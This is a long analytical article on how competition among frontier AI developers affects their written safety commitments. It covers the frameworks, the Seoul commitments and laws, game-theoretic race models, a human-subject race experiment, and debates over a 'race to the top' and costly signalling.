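# Competition between AI developers over safety commitments, and the effect of a shared workforce

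## The developers, their written safety commitments and their shared workforce

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the current highest level of capability. In late 2026 the American ones are OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google DeepMind (Gemini), Meta, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI, which merged with his rocket maker SpaceX earlier in the year. The main Chinese ones are DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai, formerly Zhipu. Outside experts graded nine companies for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which covers all of these except Microsoft, plus the French company Mistral. The institute is a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology.

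Most of these companies have promised in writing to hold back a model or stop work on it under certain conditions. They made these promises while competing with each other for nearly everything.

Anthropic and OpenAI compete for customers. Goldman Sachs, the lead bank on Anthropic's share offering, expected Anthropic to take in $53 billion in 2026, while OpenAI expected to take in $35 billion, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s giant IPO puts the heat on OpenAI*. The two companies count sales through cloud partners differently, so these figures are only roughly comparable. OpenAI has been offering business customers discounts to undercut Anthropic. Both companies also need large amounts of outside investment. Late in 2026 Anthropic listed its shares at $83 each, and in the same month OpenAI raised $11 billion privately, as IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic's 5 Biggest Rivals* reported. Some competitors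 are also investors or partners. Google owns about 13.7% of Anthropic, and Microsoft is OpenAI's largest partner while selling its own AI tools to the same corporate buyers.

The developers also race for staff and for the best model, though they dislike the word "race" in public, as the technology commentator Siegler (2026) pointed out in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta released 12 models between October 7 and November 18, 2026, and 44 in the year to November 18, or close to one a week, according to Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026), an article from a Hindi daily. Some of the 44 are small variants, but a company that has promised to test its models for dangerous abilities before release has to fit the testing into that schedule.

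### What a safety framework contains

A safety framework is a company's published document on how it will test its models for severe risks and what it will do if it finds them. Most frameworks use capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that call for stated safeguards once a model reaches them. In an if-then commitment, the company promises that if a model reaches a threshold, it will apply the safeguards or stop. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard example. If a model can meaningfully help novices create and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, the developer tightens its security, restricts how people can use the model and monitors that use in real time.

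The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) bases its biological threshold on a threat model, meaning a plausible path from some ability of an AI model to severe harm. It defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The framework then sets two levels on that path.

A model reaches the lower level, "High", if it gives a novice (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat, compared with what the novice could do using the tools of 2021. Once a model reaches High, OpenAI must guard its weights to a stated security standard, since anyone who steals them can run the model without the company's controls. OpenAI must also have working safeguards against misuse before it releases the model to outsiders. A model reaches the upper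 level, "Critical", if it could help an expert develop a new agent as dangerous as the worst known ones, or could carry out the whole engineering process through laboratory equipment with no human involved. OpenAI has not worked out which safeguards would be enough for such a model, and has committed to halting further development until it has.

OpenAI itself judges whether it has kept its safety commitments. Its internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, its leadership can accept or reject them, and a committee of the board oversees the process. For this reason, the Future of Life Institute recommends that OpenAI take away its leaders' power to overrule the group.

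The other is the baseline. If "dangerous" meant "more dangerous than what is already on the market", every careless release by one company would loosen the rules for the rest. A comparison with the tools of 2021 avoids that. In a footnote to its first framework, Anthropic (2023) excludes other companies' language models from the baseline because counting them would invite a "race to the bottom", in which each company lowers its safety effort because others have done so or may. A promise of this kind, which holds whatever competitors do, is a unilateral commitment. The force of a competitor-contingent commitment depends on what competitors do or are known to do.

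The condition that triggers stronger safeguards is also less clear-cut than the written commitments suggest. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers announced they could not rule out that a new model had crossed a threshold, or that further testing would show it had, and applied the stronger safeguards as a precaution. This is to the companies' credit, but a lot depends on how much doubt a company is willing to act on, and the frameworks mostly leave that to judgment.

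### The first frameworks and the Seoul commitments

The idea of responsible scaling policies came from outside the companies. Paul Christiano and ARC Evals were developing it under that name in 2023. ARC Evals, now called METR, was a group at the nonprofit Alignment Research Center that tested models for dangerous abilities. Anthropic published the first such policy on September 19, 2023, and credited both Christiano and ARC Evals in it.

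That first Responsible Scaling Policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the American biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. Level 1 covered models that plainly pose no risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program. Level 2 covered models that showed early signs of dangerous knowledge but were too unreliable for it to be of much use, and Anthropic placed Claude 2, its model at the time, there. A level 3 model would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse or show early signs of being able to copy itself and operate on its own. Anthropic had not yet defined level 4, but promised to do so before it first trained a level 3 model. The commitment that drew the most attention was to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever the company's ability to build them exceeded its ability to meet the matching safety standard.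 In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement written around the time of the British AI safety summit that November, Anthropic said it was adopting the policy "unilaterally" and would like every frontier developer to adopt one. Anthropic was therefore both binding itself and setting an example, and it could remain bound even if no other developer followed.

OpenAI followed with the first version of its Preparedness Framework before the end of 2023. Google DeepMind announced its Frontier Safety Framework on May 17, 2024. *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) calls the thresholds Critical Capability Levels and covers four areas: autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research. Google DeepMind would run "early warning" tests often enough to notice a model approaching a level, and would then apply a mitigation plan. The plan would take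 into account "the overall balance of benefits and risks", but the announcement contains no flat promise to pause, so the commitment is looser than Anthropic's. Dragan, King and Dafoe thought the risks were still beyond the reach of existing models.

Four days later, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists them. The signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, xAI, Amazon, Mistral and the Chinese company Zhipu, but not DeepSeek or Alibaba. Each agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025, stating which risks it would treat as intolerable. Each also agreed that it would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all"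 if safeguards could not keep a risk below the company's threshold. The commitments were voluntary, and each company would set its own thresholds, with input from governments and others.

By December 2025 twelve companies had published a framework. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares them, and the rows for the six American developers look like this:

| Developer | Framework in December 2025 | Risks covered | Conditions for halting development? |
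|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy 2.2 | CBRN weapons; autonomous AI research; cyber operations | Yes |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework 2 | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 | CBRN; cyber; harmful manipulation; machine-learning research; misalignment (a model pursuing aims its makers did not intend) | Yes |
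| Meta | Frontier AI Framework | Cybersecurity; chemical and biological | Yes |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | CBRN weapons; offensive cyber operations; advanced autonomy | Yes |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework | Malicious use, including CBRN and cyber weapons; loss of control | No |

Some of the commitments marked "yes" in the last column are much firmer than others, and the column shows only one point in time. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute judged that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped their pledges to pause unilaterally.

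Chinese developers are mostly missing from this record. Bengio and colleagues note that seventeen Chinese companies made their own pledges through an industry alliance in December 2024, but the Future of Life Institute found no published framework from Z.ai, Alibaba or DeepSeek. Alibaba and DeepSeek had never signed the commitments made at Seoul, but Z.ai had signed under its old name and broke its promise, since it was by then more than a year past the deadline.

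### What the law now requires

Some of these commitments are now required by law. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework that describes how they set and assess their capability thresholds. This duty applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and violations carry penalties. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that it covers roughly five to eight companies. In the European Union, the AI Act imposes safety duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. Companies can show that they meet those duties by signing a Code of Practice, which requires them to define measurable tiers of risk. By December 2025, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had signed. Meta had not, so it has to satisfy the Act in some other way.

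Most of the content of these frameworks is still voluntary. California can penalise a company for breaking its own framework, but the company sets the thresholds and decides what happens when a model reaches one. The division between required and voluntary commitments is unusually clear at OpenAI, which now keeps two documents. The *Frontier Governance Framework* is meant to satisfy the two laws, and counts a risk as systemic if a single incident could cause about 50 or more deaths or $1 billion of damage. The older Preparedness Framework is voluntary and starts at thousands of deaths. It covers OpenAI's own approach to the gravest risks, including practices that go beyond legal requirements, and contains the promise to halt development at "Critical".

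### Companies founded by each other's former staff

The people who write and carry out these commitments come from a small pool, and several of the companies were founded by people who had helped found or lead OpenAI. Musk co-founded OpenAI in 2015 and started xAI in 2023. Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice president of research, left with his sister Daniela and several colleagues, and they founded Anthropic in 2021. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, left in May 2024 and announced Safe Superintelligence the next month. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, launched Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025. John Schulman, another OpenAI co-founder, joined her there as chief scientist after about half a year at Anthropic.

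Former Google employees are spread almost as widely. Sutskever and Dario Amodei both worked at Google before OpenAI. Mustafa Suleyman co-founded DeepMind and then Inflection AI (one of the Seoul signatories), and has run Microsoft's consumer AI division since 2024. Former DeepMind and Meta researchers founded Mistral. The outside evaluators also have ties to the developers. Christiano used to lead alignment research at OpenAI, and Beth Barnes, who founded METR, worked there too. The Chinese companies have other origins. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund and Z.ai out of Tsinghua University, so any effect of shared staff on safety practice is probably weaker in Hangzhou and Beijing than in California and London.

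The frameworks may resemble each other because the same people keep writing them, but companies can also read each other's documents. In footnotes to its 2025 framework, OpenAI acknowledges that two of its internal reports parallel ones in Anthropic's policy, and that Meta's framework partly informed its criteria for choosing which risks to track. The first question about the shared workforce is therefore whether it changes anything that published documents would not have changed anyway. People who move may carry a former employer's practices with them. Or they may gather where colleagues already agree with them, which would make one company more careful and another less so without changing the total. Staff who know and trust each other across companies might also act together to hold their employers to the commitments they signed.

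The other two disputes concern the companies themselves. One is how companies can distinguish themselves on safety, and whether recruits, customers or investors reward those that do, given that outsiders can read a framework much more easily than they can check whether the company follows it. The other is whether competition weakens the commitments. The texts have certainly changed, and Anthropic (2026) lists eight versions of its framework between September 2023 and May 2026. But a company may rewrite a commitment because a rival is catching up, because a new law has made the old wording obsolete, or because the tests did not measure what it had hoped, and the revised text can look much the same in each case.

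## The view that competition makes AI developers less careful

The argument that competition makes developers less careful rests on three premises: being careful slows development, being first brings an advantage, and much of the harm from an accident falls on people outside the company that caused it. If all three are true, each company takes more risk than the companies would choose if they could decide together, even if none of them is reckless.

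Safety testing slows developers down because it uses chips that could be training the next model and delays the release of finished ones. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), the rewards for being first include market share, better access to data and talented staff, and the chance to set the industry's standards. A company also cannot pay out more than it owns, so once an accident is large enough to bankrupt it, a larger one costs it nothing extra. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, counts this among the standard reasons companies in any industry take too little care.

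Every company would be better off if all of them were careful, but each gains by being slightly less careful than the rest, which leads to a race to the bottom. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes this as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which racing is each side's best choice whatever the other does, and then disputes the payoffs. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.) At least one developer has accepted that the argument applies to itself. OpenAI worried in its charter about a race late in AGI's development "without time for adequate safety precautions" (quoted in Felstead, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, 2025). It promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to AGI first.

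### Racing to the precipice

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman turned the argument into a small mathematical model in *Racing to the precipice* (2013), and most later work starts from that model. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, set by chance between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is c − s, so precautions lower it, and the highest score wins.

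The winner's AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team gets 1 if it wins and its AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e is "enmity", or how much it minds losing. A team with e = 0 does not care who wins, while a team with e = 1 finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The maximum µ measures how much skill matters. When µ is large, differences in skill outweigh anything a team could gain by taking less care over safety.

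Suppose two teams compete with µ = 1.5 and e = 1, and neither knows its own capability or its rival's. (A team may know its budget well and still have little idea how hard the problem is.) If both are completely safe, each wins half the time and expects a payoff of 0.5. If one team lowers its safety, s, from 1 to 0.9, it wins about 56 percent of the time, its AI works in nine out of ten of those cases, and its expected payoff rises to about 0.51. The other team has the same incentive, so both keep lowering their safety until they reach s = 0.75.

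At that point, a further small cut of ε in safety raises a team's chance of winning by ε/1.5. Winning is worth 0.75 more than losing, so the team gains 0.5ε. But it would have won half of the races anyway, and in those the cut adds ε to the chance of disaster, which lowers its expected payoff by 0.5ε. The gain and loss cancel, so neither team benefits from changing its safety level alone, which economists call a Nash equilibrium. One race in four now ends in disaster, and each team expects 0.375 instead of the 0.5 it could have had. For n teams, the equilibrium safety level is s = µ/(en), capped at 1.

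Information changes the calculation. If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), so weak teams take the biggest risks. If everybody knows everything, the strongest team always wins, and its safety equals its lead over the runner-up divided by e. It cuts safety just far enough that the runner-up would have to run too large a risk to overtake it. With µ at 1.5, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

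| What the teams know | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 25% | 70% | 0% |
| Only their own | 50% | 75% | 33% |
| Everybody's | 52% | 75% | 30% |

Adding teams usually increases the danger, except when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot. Extra teams then reduce the danger, because only weak teams skimp on safety and a weak team is less likely to win against more competitors. At µ = 5 and e = 0.5, the risk is 3 percent with two teams and 1.3 percent with five.

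Lower enmity always helps, and it may be the easiest of these numbers to change. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, merging projects or agreeing on common aims. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) uses the same model to study an arrangement in which the winner shares its gains, so that the losers are less badly off.

The researchers were surprised to find that teams in the model are safest when none of them knows any team's capabilities, including its own. At full enmity, the danger is greatest when every team knows all the teams' capabilities.

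### What the models of 2026 change

In Armstrong's model, teams choose once and then the race is over. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can adjust their speed at every moment while watching each other. Speed runs from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing), and safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed g between the two. No disaster can happen while the leading firm's capability is at or below the safety level. Above that level, a disaster can strike at any time and permanently end both firms' profits. Until a disaster strikes, a firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's.

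The firms could pace themselves, advancing exactly as fast as safety does. Whether they do depends on what Fudenberg and Koh call the effective hazard, a constant disaster rate equivalent to the danger the firms would face if both raced from the safety level. If this hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), the extra profit growth both firms get from racing together, permanent pacing is impossible. If it is above (1 − g)α, the growth a firm gives up by slowing down alone, racing by both firms cannot last, because a firm in the lead gains by slowing down for a while, even if its rival never does. Between the two cutoffs, racing and pacing are both stable.

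In one of their examples, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, and the effective hazard is 0.9. Both firms would do better if both paced. But if its rival is set on racing, the leader earns 0.3396 per unit of its starting profit by slowing down and 0.3448 by racing, so it races for a gain of about 1.5 percent. Between the cutoffs, a firm's choice depends more on what it expects its rival to do than on how dangerous the technology is.

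This changes the race-to-the-bottom argument, because a large enough shared danger can stop the race. In the model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), however, the catastrophe enters every player's payoff and cancels out when they decide when to deploy, so even an enormous one deters nobody. I suspect the models differ because they make different assumptions about what slowing down achieves.

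In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader that pauses lowers the danger immediately. If a firm expects a catastrophe to be equally likely whichever firm deploys first, it gains nothing by holding back.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model competition between firms that each divide limited resources between speed and safety. Splitting the same total resources among more firms shifts spending towards speed and makes a disastrous outcome more likely. Past a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though reaching AGI would, on average, leave them worse off. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win. This may be why some executives warn about AI while investing billions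 in it. Giving each firm more resources makes the outcome safer when the number of firms is below the critical number, and more dangerous when it is above. Limits on computing power could therefore increase the danger in a market with few firms.

Neither model shows how much each incentive contributes to the hurry. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to measure this. In Gan's model, three labs go through a "takeoff", which begins with AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides what share of its computing power to spend on making models more capable. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out the stakes of all three, and finishing earlier improves a lab's odds of winning a commercial prize. When the labs race, they devote 50 percent of their computing power to capability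 research and finish in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximises their joint profit, they devote 0.06 percent and finish in 69 months, with a 6 percent chance of catastrophe.

Gan asks how much safer a month's delay must make things before a lab accepts it. The measure is accumulated hazard, where a total of 0.12 means roughly an 11 percent chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule, a month has to remove 0.0025. For a racing lab it has to remove 0.083, which breaks down as follows:

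- 0.0025 is impatience, since later profits are worth less.
- 0.005 arises because each lab counts only a third of the danger it adds.
- 0.075 is the contest for the prize.

Removing competition between the labs cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 12 percent, which is 91 percent of the reduction under the common rule. But if each lab first takes into account all the danger it adds, the chance falls to 33 percent, and removing competition then accounts for only 39 percent of the total reduction. Competition's average share, across whether it is removed first or second, is 65 percent. If racing carries a 25 percent chance of catastrophe instead of 75, that average drops to 44 percent.

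These figures are hypothetical. The 75 percent comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan set the strength of the contest so that labs would choose to spend 50 percent. The model therefore cannot show that the real contest is strong. But if labs are racing that hard despite that much danger, the model shows that impatience and shared risk are too weak to explain it.

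The models differ on what one careful company can achieve. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that when a company can credibly commit to more safety, its rivals should slow down too. In Gan's model, if one lab drops to the common-rule level, the other two cut back only from 50 to 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent, a reduction about a quarter as large as the same rule would achieve if it bound everyone. When one of three labs makes a small cut, its rivals slow down only if the prize is worth more than three times what each lab keeps anyway, and they speed up if it is worth less.

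### Whether it helps to know a rival's position

Armstrong and colleagues found that information makes a race more dangerous. Fudenberg and Koh find nearly the opposite. They add a delay between when a firm builds a model and when its rival can see it. A firm can race in secret during that delay and have a lasting lead by the time its rival notices. At low levels of danger, no delay is short enough for pacing to survive. At intermediate levels, pacing survives only if the delay is short enough, and at high levels it can survive any delay. They conclude that firms could benefit from embedded evaluators, outside assessors with continuing access to a company's systems, who would reveal progress before release.

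In Fudenberg and Koh's earlier *Racing to Ruin* (2026), a firm that stops cannot start again. When the danger is high, each firm wants to stop if and only if the other does. If monitoring is so poor that neither can see clearly whether the other has stopped, they end up in a war of attrition, each waiting for the other to stop first.

The disagreement comes mostly from whether developers move once or repeatedly. Armstrong's teams move once, so a team that learns its rival is close can only respond by cutting corners. Firms that move repeatedly can use the same knowledge to hold back for as long as their rivals do. Repeated moves seem closer to an industry that releases a new model almost every week, though a company that believed its next model would settle the race would be in the same position as Armstrong's teams.

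Gan considers a more radical kind of openness, in which every lab publishes its capability findings immediately. In the model, no lab can then get ahead and each lab's research advances the whole field, so labs slow to the pace they would keep under a common rule. In practice, labs publish late and leave things out, and what they publish also reaches foreign rivals, which the model omits.

### An experiment with human players

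Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had pairs of paid volunteers compete in an online race. Each player acted as a technology company and chose Safe or Unsafe in every round. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also earned more in each round, with 2.4 units rather than 1 against a Safe opponent, and 2 rather than 0.6 against an Unsafe one. After the fifth round, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, but could then lose everything. The probability of that loss rose with the player's share of Unsafe choices, up to 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group.

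The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 people. On average, players chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time in the 10 percent group and 56 percent of the time in each of the other two. Both of the researchers' preregistered predictions failed. Players facing a 90 percent maximum were no more careful than those facing 60 percent (a difference of 0.03 standard deviations), and players' willingness to gamble in a separate task did not predict Unsafe choices. The 10 percent group, which the researchers added later, chose Unsafe more often than the others by about a third of a standard deviation.

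The result in the title comes from exploratory analysis. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step that a player was behind raised the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a third. The evidence is weak, because the effect is barely significant (p = 0.048) in a regression that accounts for the player's first move and not significant (p = 0.113) in one that does not. After a player's own Unsafe move, the pattern tends to reverse. Winners also chose Unsafe more often than losers, as expected, since Unsafe is faster.

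The evidence for an effect of the opponent's last move looks stronger. Players had roughly twice the odds of choosing Unsafe if their opponent had just done so, though this effect also narrowly misses significance in the regression the researchers had planned in advance (p = 0.057). Players also tended to return to Safe after their opponent played Safe, which is the kind of response that pacing relies on.

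Every player had a rival, so the experiment cannot show that people would have been more careful without one. Only a winner could suffer the loss, so it tested how people in a race trade speed against their own risk. It did not include harm to others, which this view assumes.

### When the premises fail

These results depend heavily on the contest having a single winner. If the contest in Gan's model is half as decisive, racing labs spend 8 percent of their computing power on capability research and the chance of catastrophe is 49 percent. The market of late 2026 does not look like a contest with one winner, since Anthropic and OpenAI both expect tens of billions of dollars in sales. *Against racing to AGI* argues that the gains from racing may be smaller than racers think and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. But a company that believes the first AGI will decide everything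 has the incentives of a winner-take-all race, even if that belief is wrong.

Safety does not always put a company at a competitive disadvantage, either. Customers can leave a company whose product injures them, and Trout argues that this market pressure adds to the fear of lawsuits. It may well make models more reliable, but it gives much less protection to the victims of an engineered disease, who were never customers. The race to the bottom is then limited to precautions that take time and that buyers do not pay for, such as holding back a finished model because it endangers strangers. The safety frameworks centre on commitments of this kind.

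Racing cancels part of the benefit of safety progress, even when that progress doesn't slow development. In Gan's model, if safety research became 25 percent more productive and labs kept the same pace, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 percent. Because racing labs respond by speeding up, it would fall only to 66 percent.

Who bears the harm can make developers more careful or less. In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe is still 33 percent when each lab counts all the danger that its own research adds, because there is still a prize to win. Harm that falls on all the competitors can help, since it gives each of them a reason to want the others to be careful. This could apply to smaller accidents too. Trout discusses how an AI version of the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident would damage the whole industry's reputation.

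The worst case is an accident that ruins outsiders but leaves the companies in business. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms slow down only because a disaster would end their profits. Without that threat, no amount of danger to the public would slow them, unless they cared about the public for its own sake or the law made them pay for the harm.

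## The view that companies can compete to be safer, and its critics

A company has a selfish reason to be careful if the people it wants to hire, or sell to, prefer careful companies. Competition for those people could then raise safety standards, which supporters of this view call a race to the top. The best known supporter is Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. He used the phrase in testimony to the US Senate in July 2023, two months before Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy (Amodei, 2023).

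Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that a careful company can make its competitors' models safer as well as its own. Other companies can adopt the safety techniques it publishes. Its responsible practices attract the best researchers, which encourages other companies to match those practices. Publishing detailed risk analyses also helps the public and governments oversee the whole industry. The standard Amodei sets is that the total risk from AI should be lower than it would be if Anthropic did not exist.

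He accepts that commercial competition drives a race to the bottom, and proposes the race to the top as a way to counteract it. He does not mean a race to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI.

Published techniques and risk analyses could help even if companies did not compete. The argument about researchers is that competing for them makes companies more careful, so it directly answers the concern about a race to the bottom. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, every precaution lowers a team's score. If a precaution also attracts better researchers, it may raise the score instead.

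### How new recruits put pressure on rivals

Amodei writes that some candidates turn down other developers and join Anthropic partly because of a practice, X, that Anthropic is known for. He then asks them to tell those other companies that X was the reason. Once a few people have done this, he writes, the other companies almost always "become much more interested in X". He has sometimes seen customers and the media have a similar effect.

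This can work even if nobody at the rival company cares about safety. Its managers only have to want the researchers they are losing and expect that adopting X will win back enough of them to make it worthwhile. Amodei compares the process to Adam Smith's invisible hand and thinks people underestimate it because nobody organises it.

The evidence is weak because Amodei is describing the success of his own strategy and does not name a practice or a rival. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether a company changed its behavior or why. A company can also become much more interested in a practice without adopting it.

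### When a practice shows that a company is serious

Recruits will find it harder to tell which developers take safety seriously than this account suggests, because every developer claims to and recruits cannot see inside the companies before they join. They need a costly signal, an act that shows a company is serious because an unserious company would not find it worthwhile.

Suppose a company can win recruits worth 3 by testing each new model for an extra month before release. The month costs a company that is serious about safety 2, because it values what the tests find, and costs an unserious company 5, because it counts only the lost sales. The serious company would gain 1 by testing and the unserious one would lose 2, so only the serious company runs the tests, and recruits can tell the two apart. If companies only had to announce that they care about safety, both would do so because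 it costs nothing, and recruits couldn't tell them apart.

In this example, though, the unserious company's models are no safer than before. It will copy the practice only if the recruits are worth more than 5. If they are worth 6, copying leaves it 1 better off, so the practice can spread, but then it no longer shows which company is serious. A reward big enough to move companies that don't care about safety therefore makes the practice a worse guide to which ones do. The serious company then has to adopt something harder to stand out again, which would presumably turn a single improvement into a race.

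An unserious company might also find a version of the practice that looks the same from outside but costs only 1, such as a month of tests it knows the model will pass. If recruits cannot tell the difference, the company's best choice is to fake the practice.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, divides costly signals in AI into four kinds according to when the sender pays:

- A company ties its hands by making a public promise, and pays if it breaks the promise.
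- It sinks costs at the start, for example by building testing facilities.
- It pays in instalments when it accepts a continuing burden, such as regular verification.
- It pays a reducible cost when it can earn some of the money back later, as with research into models that people can interpret.

Safety frameworks mostly commit a company to future restrictions, so they burden it only if somebody notices a broken promise and penalizes the company. Amodei has also pointed to sacrifices Anthropic had already made. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* in March 2025, an interviewer suggested that a cynic would call Anthropic's mission marketing. Amodei replied that the company had paid a team to study the inner workings of AI models for about four years before the work had any commercial value, and had published all of it. He also said Anthropic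 had held back the first version of Claude for roughly six months, shortly before ChatGPT appeared, because it was unsure of the model's safety and did not want to start a race.

That delay may have been very expensive, but Anthropic could not have known how popular ChatGPT would be, and recruits could not respond to a delay they had not heard about. A more recent delay was public. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) quotes a post in which Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model (the long first stage, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data) by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. This delay is harder to interpret, because outsiders cannot tell whether pretraining could otherwise have started on time.

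Employees are better placed to see what a company gives up. Amodei (2023) said in *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit* that he had spent 10 to 20 percent of his time for three months on the first Responsible Scaling Policy, and that a co-founder had spent half of theirs. He thought this had shown staff that the leadership was serious.

The reasons that recruits give are also easy to fake. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes Amodei's recruiting method but worries that candidates will name X to look like a good cultural fit for Anthropic. The companies they turned down would then get a false idea of what recruits care about. Amodei makes his request only after a candidate has accepted, so flattery can't help the candidate get the job. But a new hire still has reason to please the chief executive, and may be more comfortable telling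 a rejected employer about X than about the pay.

Standards could still rise, because a rival that believed the flattery would have a reason to adopt X. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thinks the effects are usually good. The risk is that companies compete over whatever is fashionable among applicants, whether or not it makes the models safer.

### The spread of safety frameworks after September 2023

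Supporters of the race to the top point mainly to safety frameworks, which eleven other companies published after Anthropic did. Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations that the other companies "all followed suit" within a few months. In February 2026, Anthropic named only OpenAI and Google DeepMind as having adopted similar frameworks within a few months. OpenAI took three months and Google DeepMind eight. More than half of the twelve companies announced their frameworks only in 2025, according to the second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025).

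Governments asked for much the same thing throughout. In September 2023, the British technology secretary asked leading developers to set out their safety policies before the summit at Bletchley Park. The UK Government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) lists "responsible capability scaling" first among the nine areas the request covered. This meant deciding in advance which risks to monitor, whom to notify and at what level of danger to slow down or pause. Six companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, had published answers by October 27, according to the UK Government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*.

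The British request is unlikely to explain Anthropic's policy, which came out the same month after about three months of work, but it could well have influenced OpenAI's. In October 2023, a month after Anthropic's policy came out, OpenAI announced a team that would write a "Risk-Informed Development Policy". *OpenAI's Approach to Frontier Risk*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policy documents, describes a paper that OpenAI prepared for the summit. The paper presents the framework then in development as progress on voluntary commitments the company had made in July. OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025) also presents the company's safety work as progress on promises to governments. These documents are only weak evidence that OpenAI did not imitate Anthropic, because a company reporting to governments has little reason to credit a competitor.

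Google DeepMind published its framework just before the Seoul summit. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) notes that signatories without a framework had until the Paris summit of February 10 and 11, 2025, to publish one. This deadline is the simplest explanation for the cluster of new frameworks that year.

But the governments had taken the idea partly from the companies. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI regulation, traces the Seoul commitments to the frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis for the research centre GovAI, finds that many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's. Both explanations therefore seem right. Imitation best explains what the frameworks look like, though some of the resemblance also goes back to METR's earlier work on the idea. Government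 deadlines best explain why so many companies wrote frameworks when they did.

Government pressure also had limits. Four more companies joined the Seoul commitments later, but eight of the twenty signatories, including all three Chinese ones, had still not published a framework by November 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* records that IBM had only summarised its existing practices, while Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its own devices.

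None of this shows that recruits influenced the companies' decisions to publish. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind compete hardest for researchers and published first, which is what we would expect if recruits mattered. But governments were also watching those three most closely, so the order of publication cannot separate the effect of recruiting from that of government attention. Meta and xAI recruit from the same pool but did not publish until 2025.

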